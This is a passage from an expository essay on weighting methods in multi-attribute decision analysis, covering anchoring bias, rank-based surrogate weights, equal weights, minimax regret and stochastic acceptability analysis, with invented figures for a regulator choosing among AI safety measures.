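| Third | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.144 |
| Least important | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.061 |

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the best-worst method suffers less from anchoring because its two reference points, the most and least important attributes, pull in opposite directions. The table shows that its weights are steeper, but not that they are more accurate, and the researchers acknowledge that true weights are unknown in almost all real decisions. The estimation experiment suggests that SMART and swing weights are too flat, but it can't show whether 0.555 is about right or far too high. Rezaei invented the best-worst method, so an independent test would be useful.

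The trade-off method has no starting score, but the analyst still has to choose a first value to offer. In the earlier trade-off interview, the analyst started with a 30% cut in incidents and lowered it to 17.5%, which the regulator valued as much as saving $50m a year. Suppose the analyst instead starts at 5% and works up, and the regulator stops too soon, at 15%. Saving $50m a year then seems to be worth only 40 points.

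The analyst could also have used outside checking, the least important attribute, as the yardstick, by asking how much cost would have to fall from $60m to be worth as much as the full improvement in checking. The true answer is a fall of $20m. If the regulator again stops too soon, at $15m, saving $50m seems to be worth 67 points. With the other points unchanged, audits win by 7.5 points in the first interview and monitoring wins by 5.8 in the second.

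In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people in six European countries compare flats by rent, commute and distance to the shops. The weights depended on which attribute was used as the yardstick. The attribute each person ranked in the middle got an average weight of 0.272 when the yardstick was the most important attribute and 0.331 when it was the least important. For one person, the two weights differed by 0.655.

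The researchers then generated sets of five imaginary flats and ranked them with each person's two sets of weights. The average rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Ignoring ties, this means that about 15% of all pairs of flats were in opposite orders in the two rankings.

Sun and colleagues also tested the best-worst tradeoff, which Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei (2022) proposed and which uses both yardsticks. It gave the middle attribute a weight of 0.299. They take this as evidence that the method reduces anchoring, but they calculated the weight from the same answers as the other two, so it was almost certain to fall between them. The experiment is good evidence that a single yardstick distorts weights, but it provides much less evidence about whether a compromise between two distorted sets is close to what people want.

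### Whether people have weights to report

Some psychologists draw a more radical conclusion from such results. They hold that people often have no preferences waiting to be reported and construct them while answering. Sun and colleagues trace this view to work in the 1990s by Slovic and by Payne and colleagues. Applied to weights, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone who already has weights will give the same ones, apart from random error, whenever two questions ask for the same thing.
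2. People give different weights when the method, the yardstick or the number of lines changes.
3. These differences follow the form of the question in a predictable direction, so they are not random error.
4. No form of question is neutral, so an analyst can't identify the real weights by picking the right one.

It would follow that the weights did not exist before the interview and that the questions partly created them.

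The experiments support the second and third premises well. The fourth is mostly right, because there is nothing to compare a person's weights with. The first is weak, because Rezaei's students gave biased answers even about quantities that had true sizes, so biased answers do not prove that there was nothing to report. People's rankings are also steadier than their ratings. A regulator may know that the cut in incidents matters more than the saving without knowing whether it matters 1.5 times as much or three times.

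The argument still holds in a weaker form, in which people have some firm preferences and fill in the rest during the interview. They probably fill in more when the trade-off is unfamiliar, and few officials have had to weigh five weeks of delay against five percentage points of severe incidents.

Many decision analysts accept all this, but reply that their methods were always meant to help people carefully construct a considered preference. On this view, a weight is good if the stakeholder still accepts it after seeing what it implies, comparing it with other answers and changing whatever looks wrong. Sun and colleagues add that if questions shape preferences, better questions can improve them.

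I find no fault in the aim, but it makes the analyst partly responsible for the answer.

 

Two analysts who use different yardsticks could lead the same regulator to different weights, and the regulator might accept either set. Constructing weights also takes time. The long Finnish interviews allowed for this, but an interview of an hour or less leaves time to reconsider only a few answers.

### Corrections with some evidence behind them

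Sun and colleagues sort the remedies for anchoring into three kinds. An analyst can encourage people to think harder, for example by paying them for accuracy, teach them about the bias, or change the structure of the task. They read the evidence as showing that the first two often have limited effect and that changing the task works more consistently. An analyst can change the task by having people consider why the starting number might be wrong, or by using several opposed starting points, an idea that Rezaei and colleagues credit partly to a 2015 review of biases in decision and risk analysis by Montibeller and von Winterfeldt.

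In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025), Sun and colleagues studied bisection, a way of eliciting value functions in which the level the analyst mentions first can shift the midpoint. The bias was reduced by adding an opposite starting point or by giving no starting point, which takes no extra interview time.

Teaching may still help with other biases. Pöyhönen reports an experiment in which people who understood the weighting method better were less biased by how attributes were grouped. Rezaei and colleagues warn that a remedy that works in one experiment may fail in another setting. They also cite evidence that time pressure makes anchoring worse, which is a reason to drop some questions from a short interview instead of hurrying through all of them.

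Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers with nothing at stake. In *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting* (2000), Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen were surprised that the literature contained no reports of such biases from real applications. They thought analysts had ignored the risk, not that real decision makers were immune. An official who knows the subject and has to defend the decision may well answer more carefully than a student, but may also have firm views on which attributes matter most, formed without considering their ranges.

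In the example, the cost at which the regulator finds audits and monitoring equally good is the answer most worth asking for twice. The analyst can start with audits at $35m a year, the same cost as monitoring, and raise the figure until the regulator switches to monitoring. Later in the interview, the analyst can start at $100m and lower the figure until the regulator switches back. If the answers are $62m and $75m, audits rank first either way, because they cost $60m. If the answers are $55m and $75m, the actual cost lies between them, and the analyst can't yet tell which measure the regulator prefers.

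## Weights from a ranking, and equal weights

People rank attributes more consistently than they rate them, so an analyst who distrusts the ratings can keep only the ranking. A formula then turns the ranking into surrogate weights. *SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) proposed two methods. SMARTS is SMART with swing weighting. SMARTER stops halfway through the swing interview, after the stakeholder has ranked the worst-to-best moves, and uses a formula to set the weights. The regulator in the invented example would rank the cut in incidents first, then cost, delay and outside checking, without having to say that saving $50m a year is worth 50 points.

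Edwards and Barron also wanted to save time on value functions. *Supporting multiattribute decisions in scenario planning using a simple method* (Goodwin, 2019) reports that they accepted a straight-line value function if a step at one end of the range is worth at most twice as much as the same step at the other end. A regulator whose midpoint for the cut in incidents is 12% would fail this test, because each percentage point below 12% is worth about 2.6 times as much as each point above it.

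### Turning a ranking into numbers

SMARTER uses rank-order centroid (ROC) weights, which are the average of all the weights that fit the ranking. With four attributes, a set of weights fits if w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ w₄ ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1. All such sets together form a tetrahedron with these corners:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4)

The first corner puts all the weight on incidents, and the last treats the four attributes equally. If every point in the tetrahedron is equally likely, the average point is the mean of the corners. Cost, in second place, therefore gets (0 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.271. With n attributes, the one ranked i gets:

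wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For n = 4 the weights are 0.521, 0.271, 0.146 and 0.063.

Two older formulas are simpler. Both score the attributes by rank and divide each score by the total. For n attributes, the rank-sum scores are n, n − 1, and so on down to 1, and the rank-reciprocal scores are 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on down to 1/n. Among the formulas that use only a ranking, Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, favour a combination of the two. It gives the attribute ranked i a score of 1/i + (n + 1 − i)/n, which is again divided by the total.

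| Weights (invented figures) | Incidents, cost, delay, checking | Audits | Misuse monitoring | Staged release | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's swing weights | 0.500, 0.250, 0.150, 0.100 | **0.650** | 0.638 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| ROC | 0.521, 0.271, 0.146, 0.063 | 0.632 | **0.661** | 0.560 | 0.448 |
| Rank-sum | 0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.567 | **0.620** | 0.530 | 0.550 |
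| Rank-reciprocal | 0.480, 0.240, 0.160, 0.120 | **0.653** | 0.624 | 0.540 | 0.460 |
| Combined | 0.436, 0.273, 0.182, 0.109 | 0.606 | **0.622** | 0.535 | 0.509 |
| Equal | 0.250 each | 0.583 | 0.513 | 0.475 | **0.625** |

ROC weights rank monitoring first, although the weights for the top three attributes are within about 0.02 of the regulator's. Under the regulator's weights, audits led by only 0.0125. The ranking reverses because of outside checking, where audits score 1 and monitoring scores 0. ROC gives checking a weight of 0.063 instead of 0.100, which lowers audits' total by 0.0375 and doesn't affect monitoring's.

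Choosing monitoring instead of audits is a small mistake that loses 0.0125 of value on the regulator's own weights, which this regulator would price at $2.5m a year. Equal weights put incident reporting first, although it is the worst of the four measures on the regulator's weights. Choosing it loses 0.20 of value, equivalent to $40m a year.

### The same ranking with a wider range

A ranking contains less information about the ranges than swing points do. Adding the $100m computing facility to the list widens the cost range from $50m to $90m and raises the regulator's points for cost from 50 to 90. Cost still ranks second, behind incidents, which have 100 points, so the ROC weights don't change.

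But the measures' scores on cost do change, because each is now further from the worst level. Audits rise from 0 to 0.444 and monitoring from 0.5 to 0.722. With ROC weights, audits now score 0.752 overall and monitoring 0.722, so adding the facility has reversed the order of the top two. The facility itself can't come first, because it would score only 0.729 even if it matched the best measure on every attribute except cost.

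Under ROC, the full cut in incidents is worth 1.92 times the full saving in cost. That is $96m a year on the old cost range, close to the regulator's own figure of $100m, but $173m on the new one. The ranking and the ROC weights stay the same for any cost range between $30m and $100m, although the correct number of points for cost more than triples over that span.

Audits also come first on the regulator's recalculated swing weights, 0.708 to 0.698, so ROC weights happen to put the right measure first on the longer list. An analyst could prevent the reversal by computing ROC weights once and rescaling the weight on cost whenever its range changes. Monitoring would then stay ahead with or without the facility. But if the analyst had started from the longer list, audits would have stayed ahead, so the winner would depend on which list came first.

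### Tests on simulated choices

To measure how often a formula goes wrong, researchers need to know the right answer, so they simulate decision makers. Barron and Barrett (1996), in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*, compared three rank-based formulas in this way. Danielson and Ekenberg describe the procedure, which many later studies copied:

1. A computer draws a set of "true" weights at random and notes their order.
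2. It draws random values for several options on every attribute.
3. It finds the best option under the true weights, then the best option under the weights that a formula calculates from the order alone.
4. If both are the same option, it records a hit. If not, the value loss is the difference between the two options' totals under the true weights.

Barron and Barrett found that all three formulas did surprisingly well and that ROC was the most accurate. When Danielson and Ekenberg drew weights in the same way, ROC had a hit rate of 90% with three attributes and three options, 79% with three attributes and fifteen options, and 83% with twelve of each.

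Edwards and Barron claimed that SMARTER does about 98% as well as SMARTS. That figure is plausible as a share of value, because when a formula's weights miss the best option, the option they rank first is usually nearly as good. It can't be a hit rate if hit rates are between 79% and 90%. In the invented example, ROC weights rank monitoring first instead of audits, but monitoring's total on the regulator's weights is 98% of the total for audits. But the percentage depends on what the loss is compared with. The same loss is 6.25% of the difference between the regulator's best option (0.650) and worst (0.450).

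How the computer draws the true weights matters as much as the formula. Barron and Barrett's method treats every set of weights that sums to 1 as equally likely, as if people shared out a fixed number of points. As Goodwin explains, Roberts and Goodwin (2002), in *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models*, instead gave the most important attribute 100 points and each of the others a random number between 0 and 100, then divided each by the total. This is closer to what people do in swing weighting. With weights drawn this way, rank-sum weights did best when there were more than two or three attributes.

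A formula does well if its weights are close to the average of the true weights that the computer draws. ROC weights are by construction the average of Barron and Barrett's distribution, and rank-sum weights are close to the average of Roberts and Goodwin's. *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) shows this with a million random draws from each distribution. With six attributes, the largest true weight averages 0.41 under Barron and Barrett's distribution, and ROC gives the top attribute 0.41. Under Roberts and Goodwin's distribution the average is 0.30, and rank-sum gives the top attribute 0.29.

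They then ran each formula on both kinds of true weights, with ten batches of 100,000 problems for each setting.

| Hit rate, % | ROC, fixed stock of points | ROC, free ratings | Rank-sum, fixed stock | Rank-sum, free ratings | Combined, fixed stock | Combined, free ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attributes, 3 options | 90.3 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| 6 attributes, 6 options | 84.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 | 87.2 | 83.0 | 84.9 |
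| 9 attributes, 9 options | 83.7 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 83.0 |
| 12 attributes, 12 options | 83.4 | 73.6 | 73.1 | 87.7 | 80.4 | 81.8 |

ROC has the highest hit rate in every row with a fixed stock of points, and rank-sum has the highest in every row with free ratings. The gap widens as the problems get larger. The combined formula always comes second, and its hit rate barely changes between the two distributions. Lakmayer and Danielson recommend it because nobody knows which distribution describes a particular person. That is sensible, but with twelve attributes its hit rate is six percentage points lower than rank-sum's if the person's weights resemble free ratings.

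One of their results looks like a programming error. They tested a rule that uses linear programming, a technique for maximizing a sum under constraints, to give each option its most favourable weights consistent with the ranking, and then picks the option with the highest total. Its average hit rates at the four sizes were 34%, 16%, 11% and 8%, almost exactly what random guessing would give. Lakmayer and Danielson conclude that the method suits the problem poorly. But the rule uses the true ranking and the options' true values. In another of their tests, choosing the option that was best on the top attribute alone had hit rates between 47% and 59% with six options, so a working version of the rule should beat guessing easily.

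Goodwin tested MINIMOD, his name for a method that Wright and Cairns proposed in 2011. It uses rank-sum weights and replaces the options' values with their ranks on each attribute. He simulated 250,000 decisions, 10,000 for each combination of 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 attributes with 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 options. To try to avoid favouring one weighting formula, he drew the true weights from one of four differently shaped distributions or made them all equal.

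SMARTER tended to have more hits on small problems, but on very large ones the two methods were indistinguishable. MINIMOD's hit rate was typically about 75%, and its average loss was about 2% to 4% of the distance between the best and worst options. With more options, hit rates fell, but losses did too, because the second-best option was usually closer to the best. Goodwin acknowledges that his simulation assumes free ratings and that a fixed stock of points would have favoured ROC.

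These averages come from problems with randomly drawn values, which Goodwin drew independently for each attribute. In such problems, an option can easily be good on most attributes and win under nearly any weights. A regulator's shortlist is more likely to contain measures with opposite strengths, so the hit rates for it may be lower than in the simulations.

### Weights from real interviews, and weights with errors

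No simulation can show which distribution real people's weights follow. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) compares the weights from eight formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited for real decisions, using four measures of distance. The combined formula had the smallest average distance on all four. A formula that makes each weight 0.716 times the one above it did equally well on three. Rank-sum was generally next, and ROC did relatively poorly.

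This is the best evidence against using ROC by default. But Burk and Nehring had to treat elicited weights as the truth, and the experiments on equalizing bias suggest that these weights are often too flat. If so, their test favours flatter formulas over ROC, which is the steepest of the four rank formulas in the table of totals above. Closeness to the elicited weights also doesn't guarantee the right choice. The regulator's swing weights are closer to the ROC weights than to the combined ones, but monitoring ranks first under both formulas.

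In *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error*, Jia, Fischer and Dyer (1998) asked whether a ranking might beat ratings because ratings contain errors. They simulated people whose judgements of weights were right on average but varied at random. Weights based on ratios were better than weights from a ranking when the errors were small or moderate, and no worse when the errors were large. Both were much better than equal weights in every case. They conclude that numerical weights are usually worth the extra time, and that a ranking is a good approximation when there isn't time to elicit them.

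Their simulation leaves out bias, which may make ratings look better than they are. If a regulator's ratings are all pulled towards equality, the weights will be wrong, but the ranking will still be right. Rankings are weak when attributes are nearly tied, because a small error can swap them and every formula then gives them clearly different weights. In the example, delay has 30 points and outside checking has 20. If the regulator puts checking third by mistake, ROC gives checking 0.146 and delay 0.063, and audits beat monitoring by 0.688 to 0.599, so the mistake happens to lead to the right measure.

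### The argument for equal weights

If the weights are so uncertain, an analyst might choose not to elicit them. Danielson (2023) writes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* that before Barron and Barrett's work, many people thought equal weights performed well enough that eliciting better ones was often unnecessary.

The best-known support for this view comes from research on prediction. The psychologist Robyn Dawes studied cases where people predict an outcome from several pieces of information, such as when an admissions committee predicts students' grades from test scores and school records. Simple weighted sums had predicted such outcomes better than human judges. Dawes (1972) argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that even sums with random weights did better than real judges. Random positive weights average out to equal ones, so equal weights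 are the natural next step.

The argument depends on several premises, which hold much better for predicting grades than for choosing a safety measure:

| Premise | Predicting grades | Choosing a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| There is an outcome to predict, and someone can measure it | Yes, the grades arrive later | No later fact shows how much safety the regulator should give up to save $25m |
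| The analyst knows which direction is better on each item | Yes | Yes, since lower cost and shorter delay are better |
| Adding the items works well enough, without interactions | Usually | Only if the attributes are preferentially independent |
| The items tend to rise together, so most weights give a similar order | Often, since strong students tend to do well on everything | No, since the safest measures tend to cost more |
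| Better weights would contain too much error to be worth having | Plausible with little data | Jia and colleagues' simulation suggests otherwise |

The first premise fails for any question of value. In prediction, weights are estimates of how the world works, and equal weights can turn out to be good estimates, but the regulator's weights express what the regulator wants. With equal weights, going from a 5% to a 30% cut in severe incidents counts as much as saving $50m a year, although this regulator thinks it is worth twice as much.

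The fourth premise is the one that fails when attributes conflict, and a little algebra shows how much it matters. Take two attributes on which the options' values are equally spread, and suppose the first has twice the weight of the second, as incidents have compared with cost. If ρ is the correlation between the options' values on the two attributes, then the correlation between their true totals and their totals under equal weights is:

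r = 3√(1 + ρ) / √(10 + 8ρ)

When ρ = 0.5, r is 0.98, so equal weights give almost the same totals as the true weights. r falls to 0.95 when ρ = 0 and to 0.87 when ρ = −0.5. In the example, the correlation between the four measures' values on incidents and cost is −0.89, and r is only 0.59.

Options on a shortlist normally involve conflict between attributes, because somebody has usually removed any option that is worse than another on everything, and those that remain are each better at something. Goodwin cites related simulations by Fasolo and colleagues, in which people could choose reliably while weighting only one or two attributes, provided that the options' scores were positively related and the true weights were unequal.

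Lakmayer and Danielson's results also show how much equal weights lose when scores are unrelated. One formula they tested becomes equal weighting at a particular setting. With six attributes and six options, equal weighting had a hit rate of 54% with a fixed stock of points and 63% with free ratings, compared with 79% and 85% for the combined formula. With nine of each, the hit rates were 47% and 59%, compared with 76% and 84%.

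Equal weights are not impartial, even though no analyst or stakeholder adjusts them, because whoever writes the list of attributes affects how much weight each concern gets. If the analyst splits the cut in severe incidents into incidents that hurt people and incidents that damage property, and each measure scores the same on both, the five attributes now get 0.20 each. Incidents together then get 0.40 instead of 0.25.

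| Measure (invented figures) | Equal weights, four attributes | Equal weights, five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 0.583 | **0.667** |
| Misuse monitoring | 0.513 | 0.570 |
| Staged release | 0.475 | 0.500 |
| Incident reporting | **0.625** | 0.500 |

First place moves from reporting to audits, although neither the measures nor the regulator's preferences have changed. People in the splitting experiments adjusted part of the way towards their real preferences, but equal weighting involves no such adjustment. Splitting also affects rank formulas, but less. If the two kinds of incident tie with cost for first place and the analyst averages the ROC weights for those places, the total weight on incidents rises from 0.52 to 0.58.

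### How much time a ranking saves

With four attributes, a ranking saves the regulator three ratings, which may take only a few minutes. A ranking helps more when the list is long or the stakeholder refuses to give numbers. Goodwin was concerned with scenario planning, in which people judge strategies under several imagined futures. With four strategies, four attributes and four scenarios, they must give 64 values and 4 weights, or 16 weights if their priorities differ between scenarios.

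MINIMOD also ranks the options on each attribute. This saves no work when experts have already supplied the values, and it discards useful information. In the invented example, MINIMOD scores audits at 2.70, incident reporting at 2.65 and monitoring at 2.50, if the two measures that tie on outside checking share the average rank. Incident reporting comes close to first place because ranking treats the difference between a 25% and a 20% cut in incidents as equal to the difference between a 20% and a 5% cut.

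A stakeholder who dislikes numbers may still be able to say how strongly they prefer one attribute to the next. Danielson and Ekenberg (2015), in *The CAR Method for Using Preference Strength in Multi-criteria Decision Making*, argue that a ranking alone can lose information unnecessarily, and they let people add these strengths to it. In their 2016 version, "slightly more important" moves an attribute one place down a scale, "clearly more important" moves it two and "much more important" moves it three. The combined formula then uses these positions instead of the ranks.

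Suppose the regulator calls the cut in incidents clearly more important than the saving, and uses "slightly" for the other two steps. The positions are then 1, 3, 4 and 5, and the weights are 0.502, 0.234, 0.163 and 0.100. Audits again score higher than monitoring, 0.657 to 0.641. In Danielson and Ekenberg's simulations, adding such strengths to the ranking raised the average hit rate of the combined formula from 82.8% to 86.9%.

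As with AHP, these words mean little unless the stakeholder is comparing specific moves. People may also use the same word for different strengths. If this regulator had said "slightly" at every step, the formula would have used the plain ranking, and monitoring would have ranked first. Three such answers take as many questions as three swing ratings but are easier to give.

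## Ranking options when weights are only partly known

A formula for surrogate weights picks one set of weights out of the infinitely many that fit a stakeholder's ranking. In the invented example, the choice of formula decided whether monitoring or audits came first. The analyst can instead keep every set of weights that fits the stakeholder's answers and find the conclusions that hold for all of them. Salo and Hämäläinen review such methods in *Preference Programming*. These methods suit a stakeholder who is short of time or data, two of the reasons Sarabando and Dias give for accepting incomplete answers.

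### Dominance

One option dominates another if its total is at least as high under every set of weights that fits the answers, and higher under at least one. Suppose the regulator has only ranked the attributes: incidents, cost, delay, outside checking. These are the totals at the four corners of the tetrahedron of weights that fit this ranking, with the best in bold:

| Measure (invented figures) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | Maximum regret |
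|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | **1.000** | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.583 | 0.24 |
| Misuse monitoring | 0.800 | 0.650 | **0.683** | 0.513 | 0.20 |
| Staged release | 0.600 | **0.700** | 0.467 | 0.475 | 0.40 |
| Incident reporting | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | **0.625** | 1.00 |

No measure dominates another, because each is the outright winner at one corner.

The analyst doesn't need to check the weights in between, because any set of weights that fits the ranking is an average of the corners. The regulator's swing weights, for example, are 25% of the first corner, 20% of the second, 15% of the third and 40% of the fourth. In an additive model, the gap between two measures is then the same average of their gaps at the corners. For audits and monitoring, this gives:

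0.25 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.2389 + 0.40 × 0.0708 = 0.0125

Audits had that lead under the swing weights. An average always lies between the lowest and highest figures in it, so a measure that led another at every corner would lead it under every allowed set of weights.

An option that wins at none of the corners can still win at weights between them. If the regulator cared only about incidents and cost, audits would win with all the weight on incidents, and staged release would win with the weight split evenly. But monitoring would win whenever the weight on incidents was between 0.60 and 0.71. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) uses linear programming to test whether any permitted weights put an option first.

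### Maximum regret

The regret of choosing an option is how far its total falls short of the best total under the same weights. Its maximum regret is the largest shortfall under any weights that fit the answers:

MR(a) = max [V(b, w) − V(a, w)], over all permitted weights w and all options b

An option's gap to any one rival is largest at a corner, so the analyst can read its maximum regret from the table. Monitoring trails the best option by 0.20, 0.05, 0 and 0.1125 at the first to fourth corners, so its maximum regret is 0.20. Audits have their largest regret at the third corner, where they trail monitoring by 0.24. Staged release and incident reporting have theirs at the first, where they trail audits by 0.40 and 1.00 respectively.

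The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is monitoring. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) recommends the rule when nobody knows which preferences are more likely, because it limits the worst possible loss. The actual loss can be much smaller than this limit. A regulator who chose monitoring could lose up to 0.20, but would lose only 0.0125 under the swing weights.

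Critics object that maximum regret depends on which options are listed. Suppose the list gains a public register of AI systems that cuts severe incidents by 15%, costs $20m a year, delays a release by two weeks and lets outsiders check 80% of compliance. The register scores 0.758 at the fourth corner, which raises monitoring's maximum regret to 0.246. The maximum regret for audits stays at 0.239, so audits now rank first. Adding the register reverses the order of monitoring and audits even though its own maximum regret, 0.60, is much higher than theirs.

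This is less arbitrary than it looks, because a regulator who chooses monitoring could lose 0.246 if the register is available. The direct comparison between audits and monitoring hasn't changed, so the analyst can report it separately. Choosing monitoring over audits could lose up to 0.20, and choosing audits over monitoring could lose up to 0.24. Still, the objection is a good reason to exclude proposals that nobody would adopt from the regret calculation.

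Another solution is to learn the weights well enough to use them with any list of options. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare hypothetical results of transplant policies, whether or not a currently possible policy could produce them. The weights therefore remain usable when the possible policies change. However, participants had to answer about 40 questions on average.

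The ranking also depends on the unit of regret. A loss of 0.20 equals a fifth of the full cut in incidents at the first corner, but four fifths at the last, where incidents have a quarter of the weight. If the analyst measures every loss as a share of the full cut in incidents, the maximum regrets become 0.45 for monitoring, 0.65 for staged release, 0.72 for audits and 1.00 for reporting. Monitoring still comes first, but staged release now ranks above audits.

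### How often each option wins

Maximum regret depends entirely on the worst case, even if very few sets of weights lead to it. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) takes all the permitted weights into account. A computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the options under each set, and calculates the share of draws in which each option takes each place. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) call these shares rank acceptability indices in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*.

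With four measures, the shares can be worked out exactly. If every set of weights that fits the regulator's ranking is equally likely, they are:

| Measure (invented figures) | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring | 59% | 39% | 2% | 0% | 1.43 |
| Audits | 35% | 32% | 22% | 11% | 2.09 |
| Staged release | 2% | 16% | 64% | 18% | 2.98 |
| Incident reporting | 4% | 13% | 12% | 71% | 3.50 |

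Staged release wins slightly less often than reporting but has a much better average rank, so the analyst needs a rule to turn the shares into one order. Pelegrina and Pelissari describe two rules. The first sorts the options by average rank. The second gives each option a different place, chosen to maximize the sum of the shares for those places. Here, both rules give the order in the table.

SMAA also gives each option a central weight vector, which is the average of the weights that rank it first. This is 0.62, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.08 for audits, and 0.48, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.05 for monitoring. The analyst can show the regulator both vectors and ask which is closer to their own priorities, which is easier than stating weights from scratch. But the comparison can mislead when two options are close. For example, the regulator's swing weights are nearer to monitoring's central vector, but audits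 rank first under those weights.

The average total across all these random weights is the same as the total under ROC weights. In an additive model, the values vᵢ are fixed, so:

average of Σ wᵢ × vᵢ = Σ (average of wᵢ) × vᵢ

The averages on the right are the ROC weights, so monitoring averages 0.661 and audits 0.632. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) suggests ranking options by their scores at the centre of the permitted set of weights when the acceptability indices don't settle the order. If the attributes have only been ranked, that centre is the ROC weights.

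SMAA also measures how often the order changes. Monitoring beats audits under 64% of the weights, but a regulator who relied on ROC alone would not know that audits win under more than a third. The size of the losses also matters. *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) replaces maximum regret with expected regret, which averages the loss over the weights and counts it as zero wherever the chosen option is better. The expected regret is 0.019 for choosing monitoring over audits and 0.049 for the reverse.

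### Random weights for an AI index

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) needs no interviews, as Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) show in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, a study of national AI rankings. The news company Tortoise Media scored 62 countries on seven criteria for its 2023 Global AI Index. The weights, based partly on how complete the data were, ranged from 0.26 for research to 0.04 for government strategy. Campello and colleagues found that moving 0.01 of weight from operating environment to infrastructure was enough to make Canada and South Korea swap places.

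They then drew weights at random, first without restriction and then keeping Tortoise's order of importance. In both cases, they ranked the countries by how often each one beat each of the others.

| Country | Published rank | Any weights | Weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
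| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |

The United States and China are firmly in the first two places, which they also kept when the researchers replaced the weighted sum with formulas that discount correlated criteria. The United Kingdom's position depends on whether one accepts Tortoise's order of importance. The study can't settle whether to accept that order because nobody asked the index's users what they value.

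Campello and colleagues call their rankings more robust because they lie closer to the simulated rankings than Tortoise's ranking does. But they built their rankings from those simulations, so theirs were almost bound to be closer. Random weights also don't remove subjectivity, since somebody still has to choose the criteria and how to draw the weights.

The main objection to SMAA is that its results depend on that last choice. In the invented example, monitoring beats audits under 64% of weight sets if all sets that sum to 1 are equally likely, but under 74% if the weights come from random ratings, as in Roberts and Goodwin's simulations. Pelegrina and Pelissari use this freedom deliberately, giving a simulated ranking more weight if it gives disadvantaged groups a fair share of the top places.

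Assuming that all weights are equally likely can also be a poor guess. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, simulated people who had compared some options and predicted how they would compare others. Treating all the sampled weights as equally likely predicted 68% of the new comparisons correctly. The best method of inferring more likely weights from the earlier comparisons predicted 85% correctly, but another, a logistic model, predicted only 61%. Real people could be harder to predict, since their preferences may not follow a weighted sum.

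Supporters of SMAA can reply that treating all permitted weights as equally likely is a reasonable start when the analyst knows only a ranking, and that repeating the analysis with another distribution takes seconds. This is fair as long as readers take 59% to be the share of permitted weights under which monitoring wins, not the probability that monitoring is best for this regulator. Dominance and maximum regret don't need a distribution.

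### Ranges instead of exact ratings

Knowing that none of the four measures dominates another is little help to someone who has to choose one. Part of the problem is that a ranking contains little information. Salo and Hämäläinen (1992), in *Preference Assessment by Imprecise Ratio Statements*, extended SMART to let people give a range when they couldn't give an exact number.

Suppose the regulator gives the cut in incidents 100 points and says that cost deserves 40 to 60, delay 20 to 40 and outside checking 10 to 30. The lead of audits over staged release, in points, is:

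40 − 0.8 × cost + 0.333 × delay + 0.5 × checking

Audits' lead over staged release is smallest, at 3.7 points, when cost has 60 points, delay 20 and checking 10, so audits dominate staged release. By the same calculation, monitoring also dominates staged release, and all three dominate reporting. The three rough answers have therefore eliminated staged release and reporting, leaving only the order of audits and monitoring open. Dividing by the total points gives maximum regrets of 0.079 for audits and 0.114 for monitoring, so the minimax recommendation changes to audits.

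Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, used ranges in a real case. Marbled crayfish, an invasive species that reproduces by cloning, turned up in Sweden in November 2012, and by the next spring nobody knew whether any were still alive. The study compared six responses on four attributes: harm to other species, how long the harm would last, feasibility and cost.

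Edsman, who had more than 30 years' experience of managing crayfish, supplied the scores and the trade-offs. He compared sure outcomes with gambles and gave a range wherever he couldn't name an exact probability. For example, he preferred certain serious harm to most species over a gamble with a 60% chance of the worst outcome, which was a highly controversial method, but he preferred the gamble when that chance fell to 35%. Three such ranges left a set of possible weights with eight corners. Cost had a weight between 0.01 and 0.04, and each of the other attributes had a weight between 0.25 and 0.39.

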